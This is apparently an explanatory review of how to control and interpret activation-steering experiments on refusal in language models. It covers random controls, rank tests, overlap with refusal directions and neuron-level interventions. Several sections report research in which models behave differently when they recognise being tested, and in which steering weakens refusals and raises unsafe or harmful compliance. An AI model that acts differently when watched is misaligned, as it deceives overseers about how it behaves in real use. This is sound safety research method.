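Steering along directions for **unrelated concepts** tests whether any meaningful direction would change refusals, which random vectors may not reveal. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that pushes along directions for wealth and gender altered Gemma-2-9B's later activations more than random pushes of the same size. If meaningful directions generally disturb a model more, a random control underestimates how much a direction labelled "harmfulness" would change refusals regardless of what it represents. Korznikov and colleagues' results with innocuous autoencoder features show why this matters most for drops in refusals.

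**Reversing the sign** of the vector separates the part of its effect that depends on its direction from the part that doesn't. If the two parts add, half the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting the vector estimates the part that depends on direction, and half their sum estimates the other part. For the social events, the effects were 17.12 points when adding and −24.36 when subtracting, which gives estimates of 20.74 and −3.62 points. The −3.62 is within the 95 per cent confidence interval for the random direction's effect, from −11.16 to −1.92. The effect of Luo and colleagues' target also reversed with the sign, from 4.23 when added to −3.90 when subtracted. Kazei's direction for correct answers had similar effects with either sign, and Kazei did not count it as a way of controlling correctness.

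The prompts have to leave room for the behavior to increase or decrease. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) subtracted a direction for analogies on prompts that invite them, and the analogy score fell from 3.22 to 2.41. For refusal, borderline requests are best for testing both adding and subtracting the direction, because disturbance alone may reduce refusals of plainly harmful requests.

**Unrelated tasks** can reveal general damage, but only to the abilities that researchers test. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose steering strengths for seven behaviours, including refusal, to keep losses on three general tests within a set limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5 per cent of the chosen settings both stayed within it and kept their intended effect on new questions, compared with 72.7 per cent for a limit of 3 points. Some settings that stayed within the limit still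 damaged abilities outside the three tests. Damage can also go undetected because the sample is small, so *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of refusals to answer questions about images, does not treat unchanged accuracy as proof that its refusal direction does not affect accuracy.

### Ranking the target among random directions

Once a researcher has many control directions, a rank test shows how unusual the target is among them. Suppose the researcher adds the target and 99 random directions, one at a time, to the same harmless requests, and the target raises refusals most. If the target were just another random direction, each of the 100 would have had the same chance of coming first. The probability that the target would do so is 1/100, so p = 0.01. The general formula is

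p = (1 + number of controls that do at least as well as the target) / (number of controls + 1)

If three of the 99 random directions had matched or beaten the target, p would be 4/100.

With only one random vector, p cannot fall below 1/2, however large the gap. Testing that vector on 1,000 prompts measures its own effect more precisely but does not show how other random vectors would behave. Suppose one random direction in ten lowers refusals by 30 points and the rest do nothing. A single control then has a 90 per cent chance of showing no effect, and there is a 59 per cent chance that all of five controls show none. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* calls its one random direction a limited control for this reason, and *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* limits its claim to the particular random and shuffled directions it drew.

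A few random vectors can give a useful estimate of the average disturbance. Gao and colleagues used five, and their main effect on the original answer letters stayed between 4.84 and 5.06 whichever one they subtracted. But the smallest possible p-value is 1/6 with five controls, and 1/21 with the 20 that Raj used for each kind of control.

Comparing the target with several kinds of control requires more draws. Luo and colleagues started with 100 draws of each kind and wanted p to be below 0.01 after correcting for three comparisons. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three, so even if the target had beaten every control, p would have been 3/101, or about 0.03. With 320 draws of each kind, the lowest possible value was 3/321, or 0.0093. The target reached this against both kinds of random direction. Four shuffled directions beat the target, so p for that comparison was 5/321,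 or 0.016, which missed the threshold.

A small p-value can accompany a small specific effect. If 99 random directions raise refusals by 50 to 55 points and the target raises them by 57, p is 0.01, although disturbance accounts for most of the change. A target with a large effect can also fail the test if there are too few controls. Researchers should report the size of the gap between the target and the controls alongside the p-value.

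The test also assumes that the researcher chose the target without looking for the largest effect. Arditi and colleagues selected each refusal direction from many candidates, 160 for Llama 3 8B. A fair random control for that direction would be the best of 160 random directions, selected on the same validation prompts. A rank test with 99 controls would repeat that selection 99 times. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applied the same principle when searching for features that were more active on one set of texts than another. It shuffled the labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference across all features each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, and none reached the 31.55 found with the real labels, so p = 1/201.

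## When the added direction stands for something other than refusal

Adding a direction labelled "harmful" may raise refusals more than adding any random vector does, for either of two reasons. The direction may strengthen the model's representation of harmfulness, which later layers turn into a refusal. Or it may partly overlap with the refusal direction and raise refusals directly, whatever else it represents. Random controls cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a random vector does not represent harmfulness and usually overlaps little with the refusal direction. The same problem arises with directions labelled "sycophantic" or "being tested".

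### The arithmetic of overlap

The toy harmfulness vector from the first section, (3, 4), is 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the later layers compute a refusal score by reading the activation along (1, 0). The vector's cosine with that refusal direction is 0.6, so adding it raises the score by

length × cosine = 5 × 0.6 = 3

The score rises by 3 even if no later layer uses the second axis. The refusals would be the same whether that axis represented harmfulness, sycophancy or gardening.

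This can happen even when the cosine is low. A vector of length 50 with a cosine of 0.1 raises the score by 5, more than the toy vector does. The relevant comparison is between the vector's length times its cosine and the push along the refusal direction that is enough to cause refusals.

Now take a second model that also reads the other axis, at half weight, so that its score is x + 0.5y. Adding (3, 4) raises this score by 3 + 2 = 5, and 2 of the 5 come through the feature. Splitting the vector into its overlap and the remainder tells the two models apart:

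| Vector added | Rise in score, model that reads x only | Rise in score, model that reads x and y |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector (3, 4) | 3 | 5 |
| Overlap only (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Overlap removed (0, 4) | 0 | 2 |

If the refusal direction r has length 1, the part of v that overlaps with it is (v · r) r, and subtracting that part from v gives the vector in the last row. A researcher should test all three vectors at several strengths, because refusal rates don't rise in proportion to a score. For example, if the second model refused only when its score had risen by 4, neither part of the vector would cause a refusal by itself at this strength.

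Another approach is to measure the feature separately from refusal. If a vector works by making the model represent a request as harmful, it should also change other outputs that depend on harmfulness, including those where harmfulness and refusal would lead to different words.

### Harmfulness against refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request, as the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. They computed a refusal direction at the last template token, as the difference between the mean activations on refused and accepted requests.

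Using two positions helps with the exceptions, which are harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. On average, the activations for these exceptions were closer to those of requests with the same harmfulness at the end of the request, but closer to those of requests with the same outcome (answered or refused) at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues saw this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, although in Llama 2 the grouping by outcome appeared only in later layers.

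Both directions caused refusals when added to every token of a harmless request. In Llama 3, the refusal rate at the best layer was 94 per cent for the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals in the other two models, including Llama 2. In Llama 2, its average cosine with the refusal direction was about 0.1, compared with an average of 0.57 between refused requests and the refusal direction. This low cosine doesn't explain the 94 per cent in Llama 3, because it comes from a model in which the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect.

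In the decisive experiment, Zhao and colleagues reversed the meaning of the model's reply. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding a vector that represents harmfulness should then produce "Certainly", while adding one that only pushes towards refusing should favour "No".

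| Direction added | Ordinary harmless request | Harmless request followed by the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer | "No" |
| Harmfulness | More refusals | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Refusal | More refusals | Mostly stays at "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction raised refusals in one task and lowered the rate of "No" answers in the other, so the direction can't be just another refusal direction. It also can't be a general push towards agreeing, because that would have reduced refusals of ordinary requests.

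The evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm is weaker. "No" is a word that a refusal direction should favour anyway. The model's internal measure of harm could have risen and the model could still have written "No", because the direction pushed it more strongly towards refusing words. Zhao and colleagues report similar results with other wordings of the question. Neutral answers would give a better test, such as "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless in half the prompts and the reverse in the rest.

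### Trait vectors

Most traits have a much less obvious connection to refusal than harmfulness does, so they are useful for seeing what overlap does by itself. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters along directions for traits such as sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They then counted how many of 100 harmful requests received an unsafe answer.

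Steering usually changed the share of unsafe answers to plain harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points in either direction. Some changes were larger. For example, steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness raised the share from 4 to 42 per cent. Changes were also larger when prompts were designed to weaken refusals.

A trait's label did not reliably predict its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally led to more unsafe answers, but this could be because a sycophantic model complies more, because the sycophancy vector pointed away from the refusal direction, or both. The vector for coordinating with other AI systems is more informative because its label gives no reason to expect more refusals, yet it reduced unsafe answers and had a positive cosine with the refusal direction.

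To test the pattern, Li and colleagues fitted a line for each model, predicting a vector's effect on unsafe answers from its cosine with the refusal direction. In one of the three test settings, the cosine explained between 85 and 91 per cent of the variance in this effect for five models, but only 2 per cent for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B. They chose to present the setting with the clearest effect, and each line is based on few points (about nine vectors, judging by the reported p-values). Even so, a relationship this close in five models is hard to attribute to chance.

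Results for harmless requests followed the same pattern. In the Qwen models, adding a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which had a positive cosine with the refusal direction, sharply increased refusals. Adding the self-awareness vector, which had a negative cosine, reduced them. The increase is stronger evidence than the reduction, because random disturbance seldom makes a model refuse harmless requests.

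Li and colleagues then removed the overlap from each vector before adding it. The average size of the effect on unsafe answers fell by about 15 to 25 per cent in the five larger models and 11 per cent in the smallest, so the overlap does not explain the whole effect.

Overlap with this refusal direction predicts nearly all the differences between vectors but accounts for only a fifth of their effect, possibly because vectors that overlap more with it also overlap more with other refusal directions. Suppose a model has two refusal directions at right angles, and every trait vector extends four times as far along the second as along the first. The effects are then exactly proportional to the overlap with the first direction, so a line fitted to that overlap explains all the variance, but removing the overlap takes away only a fifth of each effect.

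Li and colleagues offer this explanation in general terms, and also suggest that later layers may compute a refusal signal from what remains of the added vector, even if it is at right angles to the refusal direction at one layer. Either explanation could account for the repair's failure to make steering safe, but they have opposite implications for testing whether the model uses a feature. The remaining effect is overlap the researcher failed to remove if the first explanation is right, but it may come from the feature itself if the second is. A third possibility is that some responses change when any vector is added, which would keep an average of absolute shifts above zero.

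### Awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's capacity to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers want to know whether it changes refusals because, if it does, safety test results don't reflect how models behave in real use. The label "evaluation awareness" is not enough to predict whether refusals should rise or fall. A model might refuse more in a test because caution is rewarded there, or less because its answers have no real consequences.

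Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied three models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe to separate reasoning passages that mentioned a possible test from those that didn't. They then added multiples of the probe's direction to the models' weights instead of their activations, changing the 800 MLP rows that were already most closely aligned with it. This method is related to steering, but the size of its effect can't be compared directly with that of an ordinary steering vector.

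The edit changed how often the models mentioned being tested. On one set of prompts, the share of QwQ-32B's responses that mentioned it rose from 17.7 to 57.9 per cent with one sign of the edit and fell to 0.8 per cent with the other. Abdelnabi and Salem then gave the models harmful tasks that named real institutions and counted how often each model made the requested tool call.

| Model | Edited away from awareness | Unedited | Edited towards awareness |
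|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

Two of the models took more harmful actions when their awareness was higher. In Qwen3, both increasing and reducing awareness led to more harmful actions, but reducing it had the larger effect. The models may use the feature differently, as Abdelnabi and Salem conclude, but there are other possible explanations for Qwen3. Either edit may have increased harmful actions by disrupting the model, and reducing awareness may have had the larger effect because the permitted strength was up to five times greater than for increasing it.

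The probe could also easily have learned some refusal along with awareness from its training examples. Some of the passages labelled as aware immediately go on to say that the model should refuse. In QwQ, only 16.4 per cent of the aware examples came from responses that carried out the task, compared with 38.8 per cent of the unaware ones. If the probe did learn some refusal, adding its direction should have increased refusals, and removing it should have reduced them. Qwen3 did refuse less when its awareness was reduced. But QwQ's refusals changed the opposite way, so this mixing of refusal with awareness can't explain its result. On two other sets of prompts, Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in how often the models carried out harmful tasks, possibly because their judge had trouble with partial answers.

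Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) later used activation steering proper on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show some behaviour so that researchers can study it. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), steering away from evaluation made this model behave more as it would in deployment, even though the prompt still contained a cue that it was being tested.

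Anthropic has applied the same idea to its own models before release. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises the steering experiments behind Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the model's safety tests. The researchers used features from a sparse autoencoder and pairs of contrasting statements, for instance that a scenario was fictional or real. Steering made the model mention being tested less often, and sometimes made misaligned responses more frequent. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the increase at 0 to 8 per cent. In *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, the blogger savvyoverthinking describes a similar finding for Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card followed in February 2026, with the largest increases in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts.

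Random-vector controls are especially important for these figures because a rate that starts at zero can only rise, so any disturbance that changes it will seem to reveal hidden misbehaviour. The 8 per cent is also no higher than the compliance that some of Korznikov and colleagues' random directions produced in other models. According to gentic.news, a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Opus 4.6 approach with many control vectors alongside the evaluation vectors, which is the right way to find out how much of such a rise is specific to evaluation awareness.

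Even a perfect result against random vectors would not test whether the direction overlaps with refusal. Feng and colleagues repeated the steering in QwQ-32B, using 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues. In one pair, for example, one prompt announces a real user and the other an AI evaluator. When they steered towards the real user on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that involve tools, refusals fell from 31.0 to 23.1 per cent. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell only from 14.0 to 11.0 per cent, a drop that could have been chance. Unless the steering also added mentions of a test to other responses, at most 3 points of the 7.9-point fall in refusals could have come from responses that no longer mentioned one. The rest must have come from awareness that the model didn't put into words, from overlap with refusal, or from disturbance caused by the steering.

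### Splitting the effect by intervening on neurons

To find out which, Feng and colleagues switched from adding a direction to changing individual neurons. A neuron here is one entry in the list of numbers inside an MLP. Each neuron has a fixed output vector in the model's weights, which the MLP multiplies by the neuron's current value and adds to the residual stream. A neuron's overlap with refusal therefore comes from the model itself, rather than from how a researcher built a steering vector.

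The researchers first collected reasoning texts in which QwQ-32B mentioned being tested. For every neuron, they compared its average value in the sentences that mentioned testing with its average in the rest of the same texts, and divided the difference by the typical spread. The neurons with the largest differences in either direction became the "awareness neurons". The largest set held 30,000, about 1.7 per cent of the model's neurons.

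The intervention fixed each selected neuron at its average value from the other sentences, for every token of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, so the neuron no longer rose or fell with talk of a test. With 5,000 neurons fixed, the model mentioned a test in at most 1.4 per cent of responses on any of the main benchmarks. Fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

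A separate measurement suggested that unspoken awareness fell too. Feng and colleagues trained a probe to tell test texts from deployment texts and applied it to prompts before the model began reasoning. Fixing 30,000 awareness neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, but fixing 30,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the fall may be a general effect of changing so many neurons.

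Feng and colleagues then examined refusals on questions from SorryBench, a set of 440 harmful requests. They selected only questions for which the model's reasoning didn't mention a test before or during the intervention, so removing such mentions can't affect refusals on them.

| Condition, 30,000 neurons | Refusal rate where no awareness was voiced |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.565 |
| Awareness neurons fixed | 0.464 |
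| Random neurons fixed | 0.545 |

The fall was 10.1 percentage points, of which 8.1 were specific to the awareness neurons. So something other than the text linked these neurons to refusal. Their output vectors were a likely candidate. Of the 30,000 awareness neurons, 111 (0.37 per cent) had outputs strongly aligned with the refusal direction in their layer, about four times the share among random neurons. These neurons are few, but they could matter if they are active at the right moment.

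Feng and colleagues tested this by repeating the intervention while protecting the refusal direction. For example, if fixing the neurons changes an MLP's output by (−3, −4) and the refusal direction is (1, 0), the protected version removes the −3 and leaves a change of (0, −4). The model still stopped mentioning tests, but some of the lost refusals returned.

With 10,000 neurons and all the SorryBench questions, the refusal rate was 59.7 per cent without intervention, 54.0 with the plain version and 57.3 with the protected one. Of the 5.7-point fall, 3.3 points depended on the refusal component, and the other 2.4 remained when that component was protected. Feng and colleagues split these 2.4 points by whether the original response had mentioned a test, and found that about 0.2 came from responses that had and 2.2 from those that hadn't.

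| Neurons fixed | Voiced text | Refusal component | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% (−9 to 31) | 51% (0 to 97) | 39% (−7 to 87) |
| 10,000 | 4% (−6 to 12) | 57% (35 to 83) | 39% (16 to 62) |
| 20,000 | 5% (−2 to 11) | 48% (31 to 64) | 47% (32 to 63) |

The brackets give 95 per cent intervals, and those for 5,000 neurons are too wide to be very informative. At the larger sizes, about half of the fall came from the refusal component and little from the voiced text. The text's small contribution depends on the benchmark, because only about 8 per cent of QwQ's SorryBench responses mentioned a test. In a benchmark where half the responses mention a test, the text could account for more of the fall.

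For responses that never mentioned a test, the last column contains every change in refusals that protecting one refusal direction per layer failed to prevent. Weaker unspoken awareness is only one possible cause. Another is overlap with other refusal directions, which were not protected. The selected neurons may also do unrelated work that affects refusals. Disturbance may cause part of the change too, because the split doesn't subtract the effect of random neurons. In the comparison without voiced awareness, fixing 10,000 random neurons lowered refusals by 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.2 points in question. Fixing 20,000 random neurons produced no such fall, so disturbance can't explain the whole change. The 39 to 47 per cent is therefore an upper bound on the contribution of unspoken awareness, and the true figure could be much lower. The share for voiced text is also an upper bound,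 since the intervention weakened any unspoken awareness in those responses as well.

One disagreement with the earlier work remains. Suppressing awareness in QwQ-32B made the model refuse less in Feng and colleagues' experiments but carry out fewer harmful tasks in Abdelnabi and Salem's. The tasks, interventions and measures of compliance all differ, and nobody has yet shown which difference explains the disagreement.

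### When removing the overlap removes the real route

Feng and colleagues' refusal component resembles the overlap in a steering vector, but it may be something different, because the model's own weights connect these neurons to the refusal direction. If the neurons become active because a prompt looks like a test, and their output pushes the model towards refusal, then that push is how awareness raises refusals. Half of the effect would then be a real result of awareness, and it would be wrong to subtract it. If instead some of the neurons respond to ethical worries that tend to appear in the same sentences, the component has little to do with awareness. Only 3 of the 147 sentences used to find the neurons contained explicit refusal wording, which counts against the crudest version of this account. But one of the neurons that Feng and colleagues examined promoted words such as "refuse" and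 "avoid".

The same doubt applies whenever a researcher removes the overlap from a steering vector. Suppose a harmful request moves the toy activation by (3, 4), and the later layers read only the first axis. Harmfulness then causes refusals through the 3 units along that axis. Removing the overlap leaves (0, 4), which has no effect, so a researcher who tested only this vector would conclude that harmfulness doesn't affect refusals. So an effect that disappears with the overlap is compatible with both routes. It is better evidence for the feature if the effect survives, though another refusal direction could still be responsible.

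Steering some traits without weakening refusals does seem possible. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction from people), power-seeking and self-awareness in three models, mostly with prompts designed to weaken refusals. Steering raised the average share of unsafe answers in Qwen2.5 7B from 24.5 to 35.0 per cent, and removing the standard refusal direction from the vectors lowered it only to 33.6. They then searched for a direction whose removal would restore refusals without weakening the trait's effect or causing new refusals of harmless requests. Removing this direction lowered the share of unsafe answers to 15.7 per cent, and the vectors kept their full effect on the traits.

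The search was designed to preserve the trait, so its success shows that the trait can be separated from the effect on refusals, but not that the removed part was irrelevant to the trait in general. It also overcorrected, because a vector with no influence on refusals would have left unsafe answers at 24.5 per cent. The separation was sensitive to the number of directions removed. For the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5 7B, removing one learned direction left the effect on the trait almost unchanged, at 1.11 points on a ten-point scale compared with 1.10 for the original, but removing two reduced it to 0.49. A researcher who keeps removing directions until refusals stop changing may end up with a vector that no longer represents the feature.

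Power-seeking is also an easier case than harmfulness. A model has no obvious reason to use a power-seeking representation when deciding whether to refuse a request, so removing refusal from the vector loses little. But a harmfulness representation may exist largely to help the model refuse harmful requests, and the experiment is testing that connection to refusal.

Ordinary prompts can show which kind of overlap a vector has. The researcher needs pairs of prompts that differ in the feature but not in the outcome. For example, both prompts could give the same harmless task, which the model carries out each time, with only one including a sign that it is a test. If the sign moves the activation from (1, 0) to (1, 4), awareness alone doesn't move it along the refusal direction at that layer. The overlap in the steering vector then came from the examples used to build it, and removing it makes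 the steering experiment fairer. If the sign moves the activation from (1, 0) to (4, 4), the overlap is part of how the model responds to a test, and removing it would discard some of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

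## Effects the model would not produce by itself

A steering vector can raise refusals more than any control direction does and still play no part in the model's ordinary refusals. Adding the vector may create an activation that no prompt would produce, and later layers may respond to it differently than they would to any real request. The rise in refusals is still specific to the vector, so it supports the claim of influence, but it is poor evidence for mediation, the claim that ordinary refusals pass through the direction.

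### The natural range of a projection

Suppose a model's activations have 4,096 entries and length 100, and vary equally in all directions around zero. The squares of an activation's projections on 4,096 perpendicular directions add up to 100², so the standard deviation of each projection is √(10,000/4,096), or about 1.6. Adding 50 units along any one direction would move the projection about 32 standard deviations from its usual value, far beyond what any ordinary prompt would produce.

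Real activations, however, vary more along some directions than others, and their average isn't zero, so part of the length of 100 is the same for every prompt. Researchers pick refusal directions because harmful and harmless requests differ along them, so natural variation along these directions is probably large. Khindkar and Povarova found a gap of 146 units between harmful and neutral prompts in Gemma-2-9B-IT, so adding 50 units along that direction would cover only about a third of the gap.

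To measure whether a push is extreme, a researcher can run several thousand ordinary prompts, including ones the model refuses, and record their projections on v at the layer and tokens where the steering will happen. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) treats a neuron's value as natural if it lies between the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles of its values on ordinary prompts, and the same rule works for projections. Suppose the natural range for projections runs from −20 to 160. If steering moves a harmless request from 5 to 55, the new projection is still within that range. If steering moves it to 300, a refusal only shows what the model does at a level it almost never reaches on ordinary prompts.

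An activation's projection onto a direction can fall within its natural range even when the activation as a whole is unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, although both values came from real inputs. They also tested three common kinds of intervention on trained language models, including patching with a difference of means, and found that the altered activations, as a group, differed more from natural ones than natural ones did from each other.

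The Mahalanobis distance can measure how unusual a whole activation is by comparing each deviation with how much activations normally vary in that direction. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags patched activations with a distance above 2 by default. That threshold suits one or two dimensions, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. If the estimate covered all 4,096 entries, an ordinary activation would have a distance of about 64. Comparing steered activations with fresh ordinary ones is safer than using a fixed threshold.

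An unusual activation may also be harmless. If the unusual part has no effect on later layers, the model's refusals are the same as they would be without that part. Grant and colleagues use "pernicious" only for cases in which the unusual part triggers a computation that ordinary inputs never trigger, or changes behaviour in untested contexts.

### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how such a computation can arise in a network with three neurons that copies its input to its output. For an input x, the neurons hold (x, 0, x), and

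output = 0 × first neuron + 2 × second neuron + 1 × third neuron

The first neuron tracks the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is zero for every input but would strongly affect the output if it were active. The third carries the input to the output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5.

| Patch | Neurons | Output |
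|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along the direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching either of the first two neurons separately has no effect, but patching along their sum works as well as patching the third neuron. The two runs differ by 4 in the first neuron. A patch along (1, 1, 0) splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each of the first two neurons. The dormant second neuron then has a value of 2 and adds 4 to the output, whereas it contributes nothing in an ordinary run on 5.

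Steering can activate a dormant neuron even more directly, since a researcher can add (0, 2, 0) and get an output of 5. A vector taken from the difference between the two runs, (4, 0, 4), has no component along the dormant neuron, but a vector trained to raise the output would favour that neuron because it has the largest weight.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the idea that such an effect is an illusion. They also dispute a check that the original paper recommends, which is to remove the part of the direction that does not affect the output and patch along the rest. If most of the effect disappears, the original patch depended on the removed part. Wu and colleagues apply this check to the third neuron, which is supposed to be the genuine carrier. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4,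 0.2), and patching with it gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the check.

The patch gives 1.8 only if the researcher leaves this vector at its reduced length. If the researcher scales it back to length 1, the patch gives 5, but so does the suspect direction. At the reduced length, the suspect direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine direction's result. So in this network, the researcher can't use the check to tell which direction is genuine, with or without rescaling.

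Wu and colleagues also argue that the network can be described in more than one way, just as x can be written as x − x + x. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* concedes this for the toy network, where rotating the axes lets the suspect direction take over the third neuron's role. But it argues that real models are different, because the rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP's neurons and the residual stream.

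The two papers therefore disagree mainly about real models, and much of the argument concerns one experiment on GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and it should name Mary as the recipient. The experimenters trained one direction in an MLP and another in the residual stream so that patching along them would make the model favour the wrong name. In the table, a shift of 100 per cent means that the average preference for the right name has fallen to zero.

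| Patch | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Wu and colleagues regard 4.2 per cent as a null result. They add that the shift can look large even when the answer stays the same, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The original paper argues that the shift matters because several components usually contribute to an answer, so three shifts of this size would be enough to change it.

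Wu and colleagues are right that the effect is a fact about the network and that the check can reject good directions. But the first row of the table doesn't depend on that check. Copying everything the MLP computed for the other sentence did not move the answer towards the wrong name, so the MLP's ordinary response to the change of sentence doesn't produce the shift. (The MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel, which the original paper describes as unlikely.) The trained MLP direction influences the answer, but the evidence is against mediation. The direction in the residual stream, where most steering takes place, does much better on both influence and mediation.

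### Silent units and differences of means

A difference of means can't include a neuron that is always zero, but it can still activate one in the next layer. Grant and colleagues construct an example that is easy to restate in terms of refusals. An activation (a, b, c, d) feeds three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- unit 2 = b − 0.5
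- unit 3 = a + b − c − d

The model refuses when the total is above zero. The average difference between its two refused and two answered requests is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused request (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Refused request (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answered request (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
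| Answered request (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First answered request plus v | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second answered request plus v | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both answers into refusals. The first refusal comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for all four original requests. The second comes from unit 1, as an ordinary refusal does. The refusal rate rises to 100 per cent but does not distinguish between these two causes.

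Grant and colleagues suggest moving the steered activation to the nearest mixture of activations from natural refusals and checking whether the effect remains. In this example, that turns both steered activations into (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), whose total is zero. Both refusals disappear, including the one that used an ordinary unit, so the test is too coarse to distinguish them.

Liu and Chen's test works better here. It leaves the altered activation in place but keeps each later MLP neuron within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same outcome. Unit 3 then stays at zero, so the first refusal disappears and the second remains.

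To find out how well such tests work in language models, Liu and Chen planted artificial pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary prompts in the experiment, and switching them off showed which successful interventions depended on them. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", the distance from an altered activation to its nearest natural neighbour was worse than chance at identifying the successes that relied on a planted pathway (it scored 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance). Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway allows a small, ordinary-looking alteration to change the model's choice, while genuine successes often need a larger one. A steered activation that looks natural may therefore still work through the wrong mechanism.

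Their own test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways drove individual neurons outside their natural ranges. It was much less reliable, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models, when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

In unmodified models, Liu and Chen used pushes of up to five times the average difference between the two groups, and at most 0.2 per cent of the successes relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. This is fairly reassuring about differences of means. However, the same measure detected no more than 2.6 per cent of the successes that worked through planted pathways within that range, so unnatural combinations could be common without being detected. The tasks also involved choosing between two next words in tests of grammar, pronouns and names, so the 0.2 per cent figure may not hold for refusals.

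Trained directions did much worse. In the models whose planted pathways drove neurons out of range, 81 to 100 per cent of the trained directions' successes on the "he" or "she" task came mostly through those pathways.

### Training for a larger effect

Training can inflate an effect even without a planted pathway. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare each trained direction with a patch that copies the whole activation from the other run at the same place. This patch involves no training, so its effect comes from the model's own response to the change of input. If a trained direction changes the output more than the patch does, the excess needs another explanation. In the GPT-2 experiment, the trained residual stream direction shifted the answer by 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole activation.

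Patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it if the rest would lower the output. Suppose that changing the input moves an activation by (1, 0), and that the output rises by the sum of the changes in the two entries. Copying the whole activation raises the output by 1. Patching only along (0.92, 0.38), the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1), moves the activation by (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by 1.21. The effect is larger because the patch adds 0.35 to the second entry, which the change of input never affected, while the first entry rises by only 0.15 less.

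If the output depended only on the second entry, copying the whole activation would have no effect. A patch along (0.71, 0.71) would still move the activation by (0.5, 0.5) and raise the output by 0.5 through a dormant pathway.

To a first approximation, when all pairs of inputs share one direction that raises the output fastest, the largest effect a single direction can have is

largest effect / whole-activation effect = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

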